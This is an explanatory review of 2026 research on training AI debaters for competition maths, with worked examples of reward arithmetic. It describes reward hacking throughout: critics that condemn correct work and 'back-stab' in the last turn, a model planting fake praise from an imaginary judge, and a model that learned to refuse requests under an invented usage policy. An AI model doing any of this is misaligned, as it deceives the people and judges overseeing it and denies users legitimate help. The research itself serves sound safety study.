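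Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because its updates build on one another. A run that samples 500 outputs per step would produce the trick about once every two steps. If ten updates each doubled the trick's odds, it would appear in about half of all outputs. Deng and colleagues saw this kind of growth in one of their coding environments, where models could see a few example tests. Among the programs that passed only those tests, hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary incorrect solutions, but they eventually became dominant.

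## Maths debates trained in 2026, with better answers and a misled judge

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues published a set of reinforcement learning runs in which a debater's bad habit grew in much the same way. They trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. After about 50 updates in one run, a weak judge was rejecting many correct solutions because the critic had learned to call every solution wrong. The proposer's answers still kept improving.

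The group did the work in the MATS programme and knew of no earlier published experiment that trained debaters who could choose their own answers. In the Anthropic and New York University experiments, the debaters argued for assigned sides.

### The runs

The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both the proposer and the critic. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B saw the same problem and judged whether the proposer's solution was right. Wells and colleagues repeated the runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge.

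The researchers had also considered debates in which each side proposes a solution and the judge picks the better one. Because the debaters chose their own answers, they often wrote nearly the same solution, then either agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Making one model the critic guaranteed a disagreement.

In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge decided. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. Both debaters could reason privately before their first turn, and each piece of writing, private or public, was limited to 768 tokens.

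Two runs without a critic, consultancy and RLVR, served as baselines for the debates. The consultant chose its own answer, which made it a fairer baseline than a consultant with assigned answers. Wells and colleagues still expected it to do worst, because a weak judge would give noisy rewards and the consultant might learn to exploit the judge's biases. They expected RLVR to do best and a well-designed debate to fall between the two.

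Wells and colleagues used the proposer's accuracy on problems held out of training as their main measure, because they expect developers to use the trained model without debate.

### One step of training

Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 problems, or 512 debates in all. Each debate produced one record of what the proposer wrote and one of what the critic wrote. The algorithm sorted these 1,024 records into 128 groups of eight, with one group of proposer records and one group of critic records for each problem.

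Each record then received an advantage, equal to its reward minus the average reward in its group. An update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. A proposer that wins a debate on an easy problem therefore gets little credit if the other seven attempts at that problem also won.

The two roles have separate groups because one wins whenever the other loses. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the average reward over both roles is always 0.5. If the critic wins 80% of debates, a shared baseline of 0.5 would give most of the proposer's outputs a negative advantage, whatever their quality. These effects would cancel out over a very large number of samples, but with only eight they add a lot of noise. Separating the roles seemed to help in small trials.

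Wells and colleagues estimated that a four-turn debate step cost about $2.50, or about $250 for a 100-step run. Running four set-ups three times each would cost around $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times more.

### Accuracy up, verdicts down

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than consultancy and worse than RLVR, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were too close together to rank. The Qwen judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. Elasky and colleagues had found the same limit with prompted models, where a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting errors.

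In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, however, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more of the correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

We would expect the judge's accuracy to fall somewhat even if its behaviour never changed. For example, a judge might accept 50% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the proposer is right 60% of the time, this judge is right 66% of the time. If the proposer improves to 90%, the judge's accuracy drops to 54%, because it is wrong more often on correct solutions and now sees more of them. But Wells and colleagues also measured the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected, which doesn't depend on how many solutions are correct. That share rose, so the verdicts did get worse.

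In the transcripts, the critic attacked every solution in harsh, emotional language and kept repeating that the work was inadequate, for instance because it fell short of a complete proof. A critic can say that about almost any short worked answer. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy. It gave the proposer nothing to answer in its rebuttal and no turn in which to respond to the attack.

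### How a proposer learns from a judge that rejects it

According to Wells and colleagues, the proposer has an incentive to give the best solution it can, even when it will probably lose. The incentive remains because the algorithm calculates advantages so that only differences in reward within a group affect the update.

Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions to one problem, six correct and two wrong. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the judge accepts all six correct solutions and rejects both wrong ones. Later, when the critic argues that every solution is wrong, the judge accepts only two of the correct solutions and still rejects both wrong ones.

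| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Average reward in the group | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of an accepted solution | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Advantage of a rejected solution | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average advantage of the correct solutions | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Average advantage of the wrong solutions | −0.75 | −0.25 |

In the late case, four correct solutions get a negative advantage, so the update makes each of them slightly less likely. The two accepted ones get a positive advantage large enough to outweigh this. On average the update still favours correct solutions over wrong ones, even though the judge is right only half the time.

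The general rule is simple. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The group's average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting this from a and from b gives the average advantages:

correct solutions: (1 − p)(a − b)

wrong solutions: −p(a − b)

The judge affects both only through a − b, the difference between the two acceptance rates. A critic that lowers both rates by the same amount doesn't change what the proposer learns on average, however many debates it wins. If a falls below b, the proposer starts learning to give wrong answers.

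However, the critic's success also weakens the proposer's training. In the example, a − b drops from 1 to 1/3, so the push towards correct answers is only a third as strong, and chance differences in which correct solutions the judge accepts add noise. If the judge rejects all eight solutions, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from that problem, so a critic that won every debate would stop the proposer's training. With a judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and no wrong ones, all eight would be rejected on at least 43% of problems (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

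The same eight debates also show why the critic gets worse. In the late case it wins six and loses two, so each win has an advantage of +0.25. Two of those wins came against wrong solutions and four against correct ones, but the update reinforces all six speeches equally. If the four misleading speeches share a tone or a phrase, the critic will learn that most readily.

This kind of trick probably does more damage in a debate with a fixed critic, whose shouting always pushes the verdict in the same direction, than in one where each side defends an answer and the shouting partly cancels out. That may be one reason the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment became more accurate during training while this one became less accurate, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

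### Why the early checks looked good

To check the judge before training, Wells and colleagues ran debates with the prompted models and measured how closely the proposer's reward tracked its accuracy. They revised the prompts for the debaters and the judge until the correlation was high and the debates read well. These checks did not reveal that the judge would later be misled, because they tested it only against an untrained critic.

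The debaters' instructions also encouraged them to seek the truth, so the early critic may have been unusually willing to admit that a solution was right. Such admissions make the judge more accurate but lower the critic's reward, so training removes them, and the correlation measured at the start disappears as a result.

In another early test, Wells and colleagues let the models learn from earlier debates included in their prompts, and the debaters began to reason openly about how to persuade the judge. The group doubted that reinforcement learning would lead to the same behaviour and moved on to actual training.

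They now distinguish the design choices that determine where training starts (the prompts and the initial weights) from those that determine where it leads (the order of turns and the reward rule). They are more interested in the second kind because they suspect that the effects of the first may fade as training gets longer.

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour on two faults in the rules of the debate. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and nothing rewards it for being honest. It also speaks last in both versions, so the proposer can never answer its final claim. They saw the same behaviour with both judges and expect something similar with other models and tasks.

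They suggest two possible fixes. One is to penalise the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless. The other is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such fixes would make the rules robust or whether each would only expose a subtler problem.

Neither fix looks sufficient. Somebody has to decide whether a criticism is baseless before applying the penalty, and if the same judge decides, the critic can try to fool it about this too. Simultaneous closing statements would stop the back-stab, but the critic would still have a strong incentive to condemn correct work. It would also keep the advantage that Kenton and colleagues point to in their own maths debates, where the critic sees the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

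### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Wells and colleagues raise the possibility that misleading the judge doesn't matter, as long as the answers improve. Kenton and colleagues go further. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. They think debate can work as intended even if the critic lies, because a solution that wins anyway must be very convincing.

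This is a reasonable position, but it depends on a − b staying well above zero, which a developer without an answer key can't measure. If the proposer starts losing more often, the critic may have become better at finding mistakes or better at bluffing, and rewards alone don't show which. Wells and colleagues suggest mixing in some problems with known answers to test the judge periodically. That would catch a collapse like the one in the four-turn run, provided the judge fails on the test problems in the same way as on the others.

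A stronger judge would help, and using one may be realistic. Wells and colleagues now think AI companies might use their most capable model as the judge instead of a weaker one, because the companies consider their newest models at least as well aligned as earlier ones. The runs with the Qwen judge are closest to that case, but they are only mildly reassuring. That judge's verdicts were almost perfect at first, but it became more likely to reject correct solutions as training went on.

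### How much weight the results can bear

Wells and colleagues present the runs as an illustration and say they can't support claims about which method is better. The published curves come from a single random seed, although the group's other experiments gave consistent results. The researchers were to some extent hoping for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, so some of debate's lead may come from better prompts. They also didn't test what the truth-seeking note contributed, and they put little effort into improving the Llama judge.

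The most important missing comparison is a run with a frozen critic, whose weights don't change. Without it, we can't rule out that the gain over consultancy comes entirely from having a critic, and that training the critic only misled the judge. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments suggest this could be true, while preliminary training runs with frozen critics by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite. Wells and colleagues say they particularly want to run the frozen-critic comparison. They have also moved to cheaper training software and begun trying debates that compare two solutions.

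The evidence that the critic misled the judge is stronger than the evidence that debate beat consultancy. The misleading effect appeared with both judges, the transcripts show how it happened, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone tuned the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues object that the task was too easy. They say the Qwen model could solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, part of the rise in accuracy may reflect the model learning to do within that limit what it could already do with more tokens. Wells and colleagues had kept only the harder problems to leave room for improvement, and they say suitable datasets are hard to find because developers have already trained on so many of them.

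An easy task also weakens the signal from the judge. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight of its attempts will be correct about two thirds of the time. An answer key then gives every attempt the same reward, so the weights don't change. A judge may still accept some attempts and reject others, but those differences can't reflect whether the answer is right.

Bluffing is also more attractive when wrong solutions are rare, because the critic has few real mistakes to find and can win most of its debates only by misleading the judge. Harder problems might therefore produce better critics. They are unlikely to be enough on their own, since Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and still had to limit the length of critiques to keep the critic from overwhelming the judge.

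## Google DeepMind's comparison of debate with single-model training

In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with and without an opponent, using a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its answers eventually got worse. With an opponent, its accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed high for much longer.

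Kenton and colleagues expect AI companies to use their current models to score the training of the next ones. Many tasks have no answer key, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too long for people to read. People would instead write the rules of the debate and audit the results. The researchers suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They wanted to know whether an opposing debater could prevent it.

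### Rules and rewards

The trained model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had fixed weights and was given the same competition-style problems. In the single-model baseline, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. Both debaters could reason privately before writing.

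The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. The lone model's reward was also r.

A single model, with one set of weights, played both proposer and critic. For each problem, the training program randomly chose which role to update, so about half of each batch trained the critic. If it chose the proposer, the model wrote several solutions and one critique of each. If it chose the critic, the model wrote one solution and then several critiques of it. For example, if one critique leaves the proposer with six votes and another leaves it with two, the first gets a reward of 0.25 and the second gets 0.75, so the update makes critiques like the second more likely.

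Depending on the run, the team limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting its private reasoning, and penalized it for going over. The team also trained the model alone on rewards from the answer key (RLVR) as an upper reference.

Having the answers also let them check the judge throughout training. They measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

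TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions that it accepts, and TN is the number that it rejects.

Suppose a proposer solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.73. After the proposer learns to sound convincing, it still solves 75, but the judge accepts 73 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.95 and the MCC falls to 0.19, although the answers are no better. A rising reward with a falling MCC is therefore a sign that the proposer is exploiting the judge.

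### A small gain that lasted

The single model's reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy on held-out problems soon peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell. In debate, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps, and the judge's MCC held up much better.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, judge's rewards | 3 | 72.6% |
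| Debate, judge's rewards | 4 | 74.7% |
| Single model, answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the two single-model methods:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

Debate gained about two extra correct answers per hundred problems, a smaller improvement than the percentage suggests. The percentage also depends on a single RLVR run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

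The three baseline runs used different random seeds. Of the four debate runs, three used different word limits and the fourth used a different prompt, so the researchers did not repeat any debate set-up with several seeds. They pooled the runs for each method after checking that the debate runs behaved similarly. The debate runs varied about as much as the baseline runs, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

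Kenton and colleagues' statistical analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail. The data therefore contain less information than the same number of independent attempts would, and they acknowledge that the analysis overstates the certainty that debate has the higher peak.

Sustained accuracy matters more than peak accuracy because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training the single model. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With debate, stopping late would have reduced accuracy much less.

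A prompted experiment could not have shown this advantage, because the damage in this experiment came from the lone model learning to exploit the judge, which a prompted consultant has not yet learned to do. Prompted debates had given the judge little or no help when it could see everything. This experiment is also a fairer test of debate against consultancy than most prompted experiments, because the lone model chose its own answers and trained with the same judge.

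### How the lone model fooled the judge

The lone model learned to write comments in its solutions that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

One of the published solutions concerns a secretary who types letters from a pile. During the day, her boss puts letters 1 to 9 on the pile in order, and she types the top letter whenever she has time. By lunch, she has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

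The single model counted 2⁷ = 128 orders, since each of the first seven letters might or might not still be on the pile. It treated letter 9 as always typed next, followed by the others from the top down. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can be typed in any of k + 1 positions or may already be done, which gives k + 2 possible orders. Summing over all the sets of remaining letters gives 704.

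After its wrong solution, the model wrote an approving review from an imaginary critic that included "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." It added approving comments from an imaginary judge, called the problem an "Easy win" and ended by repeating that it wanted to be rewarded. The real judge retraced the argument, accepted the assumption about letter 9 and ruled the answer correct.

The judge's written reasoning became more superficial during training and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's weights never changed, so this must have come from changes in the solutions it was reading.

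These tricks probably spread quickly because they work on almost any problem. When the researchers trained on only 20% of the problems, the lone model's reward on those problems rose faster. The RLVR model, by contrast, lost much of its improvement on problems outside its training set. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific, so a few exploitable problems in the training data could do a lot of damage.

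Single models exploit judges in other settings too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to follow general instructions, using smaller judges to provide the reward and the larger gpt-oss-120b to measure quality. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores rose during training while the larger model's scores eventually fell. Training with judges that reasoned first gave very different results, even though fine-tuning had greatly narrowed the gap between the two types of judge on a fixed test set. A judge's performance on existing outputs can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will work as a source of reward.

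The DeepMind team also tried two ways to protect the judge without a critic. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the choice often depended on something other than correctness. In the second, the model had to write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell faster. Debate's advantage therefore seems unlikely to have come just from giving the judge a second text to compare or from making the debaters write less.

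### The critic could fool the judge too

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. In the MATS runs, the critic also misled the judge, but the proposer kept improving, probably because the critic won less often.

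Kenton and colleagues expect unrestricted critics to do this by default, so their positive result is about debate with a tight word limit.

Some critiques were useful under the limit. In one published debate, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and used a value of about 3.62 for one of the quantities in it. The critic pointed out that no numbers satisfying the problem's conditions produce that value. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer, which was slightly too low.

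At other times the critic complained about a problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority. In another published debate, the critic falsely accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, and the judge worked through the accusation and dismissed it. These examples show that the judge could tell good critiques from bad ones, but not how often it did, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

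Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. According to the team's blog post, the critic's arguments contained "a lot of silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", with bold text, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

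A short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a real mistake. One sentence may be enough for a wrong step in a maths problem, but an error in a long research report could easily take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers tested no working limit above that length. They could measure accuracy to tell whether the limit worked, which a developer without an answer key can't do. That developer could still notice a critic winning almost every debate, but would find it harder to spot a limit that was slightly too generous.

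### Did debate only slow the hacking down?

Besides adding a critic, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the baseline, so each update changed the weights less. Debate also used about half of each batch to train the critic, leaving fewer examples for the proposer. Either difference could make the proposer learn more slowly, and so take longer to discover how to fool the judge.

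As a rough estimate, suppose the runs had the same number of steps, and a learning rate four times lower made learning exactly four times slower. By the end of debate training, a proposer would then have learned only as much as the lone model had after 25% of its steps. The lone model was imitating the judge or critic in about 90% of solutions after 30% of its steps, so the habit was probably already common at 25%. The lower learning rate alone should therefore not have entirely prevented the same behaviour late in the debate runs. If the smaller share of each batch also halved the speed, the equivalent point would be 12.5% of the lone model's steps, which may have been before the habit took hold.

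The appendices report no single-model run with debate's learning rate or with half as many proposer examples. Without these controls, the experiment can't show how much of the delay was due to the critic.

Some evidence suggests that debate did more than slow the proposer down. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true score the model achieved at a given distance from the start. If a lower learning rate works similarly, it should delay the peak in accuracy without raising it. Debate's peak was 2.1 points higher, which a delay alone wouldn't explain.

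But changes to the training algorithm can sometimes do more than delay reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward. The method prevented models from hacking a model judge on maths tasks, without an opponent. Gao and colleagues found that the limit PPO places on each update seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit penalty did, but they didn't know why. Neither study tested a lower learning rate, but both show that the details of the algorithm can matter as much as the source of the reward.

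The DeepMind team got more direct evidence by pairing proposers and critics from nearby points in one debate run, up to 5% of the training steps apart. Later proposers did better against the same critic for about the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently. This suggests that the debate had stabilized and that the proposer was not slowly learning to fool the judge. However, the learning rate was so low that a gradual change might be too small to see between versions this close together.

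Slow training also can't be a complete protection, since the judge's MCC declined during debate when the researchers weakened the judge. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic also did no better than the single-model baseline, which would be surprising if a low learning rate were enough. This second argument holds only if those runs used the same learning rate as the main debates.

The critic probably contributed something, but it is unclear how much of the difference over time it explains. A simple test would be to train the lone model with the lower learning rate. Researchers could also compare the two methods at equal distances from the starting model, because comparing them at equal numbers of steps favours whichever model changes more slowly.

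Debate needed more training steps than the single-model baseline to reach its peak accuracy, and each debate requires the model to write a critique as well as a solution. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights, but giving each role its own weights would double the memory needed.

### From maths to tasks without answer keys

The main limitation is that all of these results come from maths problems with answers that a program can check, while debate is meant for tasks where no such check exists. On questions of value or taste, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one, because it can't redo a calculation. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to such tasks.

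The maths task may, however, have made debate look less useful than it could be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. When a critic exposed a mistake, the judge still had to work out whether it changed the answer, which could mean solving the whole problem. Much of debate's theoretical appeal is that the judge should only need to check the one step in dispute.

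The judge and the debaters were also similar models with similar training. A person supervising a far more capable system might make different mistakes than Flash Lite did. This similarity is less of a problem if companies use each generation of models to judge the next.

The team ultimately hopes that more accurate rewards will stop models from learning bad general habits. For example, a coding model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn to disregard what users want in other situations too. The experiment measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts, so it didn't test whether debate prevents such habits.

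For tasks without answer keys, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and measuring the results with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how the stronger judge could be fooled too. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against a small judge that reasoned before scoring, earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. It had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that prohibited them, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate.

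The small judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so the two may have shared weaknesses. But the same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which chose the model's creative writing answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Researchers who test debate on such tasks will have to read the outputs themselves, even when a stronger judge gives them high scores.

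## Rebuttals, trained critics and honesty prompts under training

Kenton and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to test three ideas from prompted debates: that rebuttals add almost nothing, that a prompted critic does as well as an optimised one, and that good instructions can keep a critic honest. None of the three held unchanged under training. This evidence is weaker than that from the main comparison, because the paper reports most of these results as curves or short remarks, without peak accuracies or the number of repeated runs.

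### Rebuttals and a weakened judge

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from prompted debates, the verdicts hardly changed, but they declined to conclude anything about training. Their post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a pessimistic view, that rebuttals add nothing and critics should be trained to speak only once, and an optimistic view, that current models can't yet make use of later rounds but could learn to through training.

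Kenton and colleagues trained models on a three-turn debate, in which the proposer gives a solution, the critic attacks it and the proposer replies. The reply earns the same reward as the solution. The judge has to rule on the original final answer, so a reply can defend that answer but can't correct it.

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, three-turn debates showed no advantage over two-turn debates. The researchers attribute this to the judge already holding up well in two-turn debates, which left little for a rebuttal to fix.

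They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge's verdicts were most reliable in three-turn debates, less reliable in two-turn debates and least reliable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With rebuttals, a proposer trained against the weakened judge came close to the accuracy reached in two-turn debates with the standard judge.

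The weakened judge's MCC started lower in those three-turn debates, but it fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's in two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This makes sense because a judge with a small but lasting preference for correct solutions still trains the proposer toward them, only more slowly.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. The proposer's rebuttals used bold text, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did in two-turn debates. The optimist was therefore partly right. The extra round became useful in training, but not because the debaters learned to write good rebuttals.

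In one published three-turn debate, the problem was to find x + y when y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. The proposer correctly found 448/81. The critic told the judge to look carefully at the derivative of (ln t)/t, which the proposer had calculated correctly and didn't need for the answer. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The paper presents this as a rebuttal helping a weak judge, but the judge mentioned only the solution and the critique in its four-sentence explanation, and might well have reached the same verdict without the rebuttal.

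Another possible explanation for the benefit of the third turn is that it gave the proposer the last word. Wells and colleagues trained debaters in four-turn debates that also included a rebuttal, but the critic spoke last, and their weak judge's accuracy fell sharply. The order of speakers may therefore matter more than the number of turns. Adding a final critique to the DeepMind debates would test this.

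The other possible explanation is that the proposer had less practice writing solutions, which make up only about a third of the training examples in three-turn debates, compared with half in two-turn debates. As in the main comparison, this could have slowed the proposer's progress in fooling the judge. It explains the higher accuracy less well, because less practice should also slow the learning of mathematics.

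The claim that rebuttals add little therefore seems right for a judge that performs well without them. Arnesen and colleagues, whose judge was much more capable than their debaters, also found no benefit from rebuttals in training. The claim is probably wrong for a judge that performs poorly without rebuttals.

### Can the critic stay fixed?

In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, a prompted critic protected against a weak judge's mistakes, and optimising that critic brought no measurable gain. If this also held under reinforcement learning, a developer could train only the proposer. That would be simpler, and a fixed critic couldn't learn to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

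Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary runs, which they report in a single sentence. Debates with these "frozen API critics" and debates that allowed a draw did about the same as the lone model or worse. They conclude from this that training the critic together with the proposer is essential.

This conflicts with both of Arcadia Alignment's findings, because in the DeepMind runs a fixed critic apparently didn't help at all.

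The DeepMind result is hard to weigh because the paper doesn't name the critic model or give its instructions, its word limit or the number of runs. The paper also doesn't specify whether "worse" means a lower peak or a faster decline. Preliminary debates with a trained critic failed too, until the researchers limited the length of critiques. If the runs with fixed critics came before that change, they may have failed for the same reason.

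Differences between the models could also explain the disagreement, since a prompted critic seems to need an advantage over the judge. The DeepMind judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself, slightly more than the untrained policy, so a fixed critic of similar ability would have had little to add. Arcadia's critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than its judge. The proposer in DeepMind's two-turn debates also got its reward after a single critique, whereas Arcadia's experiment averaged the reward over 50.

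Training also optimises the proposer much harder than best-of-20 sampling does, so both results could be right if a fixed critic works until the proposer learns to get past it. In that case, accuracy with a fixed critic should rise above the lone model's at first and fall back later. If it never rises, the critic probably never helped. The accuracy curves from the preliminary runs would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include them.

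Even if the DeepMind result is right, "essential" is too strong. A fixed, prompted critic has had no practice at persuading the judge and can't adapt to a changing proposer, and these runs can't show which of these limitations matters. In the main debates, the critic stopped improving consistently after about a quarter of training. Researchers could freeze the critic at that point and keep training the proposer. If accuracy held up, the critic would need training, but not for the whole run.

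For now, the DeepMind result is a good reason not to rely on a prompted critic in a long training run, particularly because Arcadia describes its own result as inconclusive. But the DeepMind result isn't enough to show that fixed critics can't work.

### Honesty instructions

The default instructions in the DeepMind debates call the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty is to the truth. They tell the critic to look for one error that changes the final answer, and to confirm that the solution is correct if it finds none. They describe misleading the judge as a failure in this role.

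An alternative set of instructions asks the critic for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. A critic that can't find a mistake must not suggest that the solution is correct, and should instead tell the judge which part needs the most attention. Three of the four main debate runs used the default instructions and one used the alternative. With both sets, the critics ended up attacking solutions whether or not they were correct and picking at minor details.

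The reward explains why. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge would give it all eight votes if the critic confirmed it. The critic's reward for confirming it is then 0. If a false objection changes just one vote, the critic gets 0.125. The training update therefore makes the false objection more likely and the honest confirmation less likely. The instructions affect what the critic writes at first, but they don't change the reward for writing it.

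This supports Wells and colleagues' suspicion that the effects of debaters' prompts may "wash out" as training gets longer. It also limits what researchers can learn by comparing those prompts without training. If honesty instructions make a prompted critic more helpful to the judge, the benefit may disappear during training if honesty lowers the critic's reward. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, while Arcadia told its critic never to concede. Training both critics to win might make them behave much alike.

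Unlike the debaters' weights, the judge's weights don't change, so its instructions can influence the verdicts throughout training. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that a simpler judge prompt halved one of the gains from prompted debate. Training the debaters wouldn't necessarily remove this sensitivity to the judge's prompt. The DeepMind judge is told that the critic has orders to find flaws even in correct solutions. The default critic had no such orders, but after training it behaved much as the warning described.

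The evidence that the critic's instructions stop mattering comes from only one run with the alternative set. The two sets also overlap, since both ask for a single error that changes the answer. In the debate about x^y = y^x, 35% of the way through training, the critic was still directing the judge to one part of the solution without calling it wrong, as the alternative instructions recommend. Any effect of the instructions may take a long time to fade.

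### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give a wrong answer and persuade the judge that it was right. With the standard judge, they trained this proposer both alone and against a critic with normal instructions. With the weakened judge, they added a debate in which the critic was also told to mislead the judge.

Accuracy started much lower than with normal instructions but generally recovered to about the same peak. By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction to be wrong and solving the problems instead. Kenton and colleagues think this was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

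This result appears in a section called "Debate training overrides prompted misalignment", but the lone proposer also stopped following the instruction, so the judge's reward was apparently enough without an opponent. Debate still led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge, as in the main comparison.

The lone proposer given the misleading instruction eventually learned to exploit the weakened judge, but more slowly than one given normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction. By then its reward was already high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

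The researchers describe this as a relatively mild test of misalignment, and the wording of the instructions makes it milder still. The researchers told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning first, then plan a subtle error. A proposer that followed these instructions would often have the right answer already, so it only had to learn to leave out the error. The error in the published example isn't subtle. The problem is to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. Early in training, the proposer tried one approach, showed that it failed in every case it checked, and answered 1024 anyway. This is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2 (the correct answer is 4096). The judge made several miscalculations but rejected the answer.

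The misleading instructions told the critic to invent a flaw if the solution was correct and to defend the solution if it was wrong. Only the second instruction conflicts with the reward, because a critic that successfully defends a wrong solution loses. When the judge is easy to fool, inventing flaws can win votes, so the reward gives the critic no incentive to stop. With the weakened judge, the critic was still inventing arithmetic errors late in training, and the judge often accepted them. The judge's verdicts were worse than with normal instructions, although the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level. Instructions can therefore have a lasting effect when they encourage behaviour that the reward also favours.

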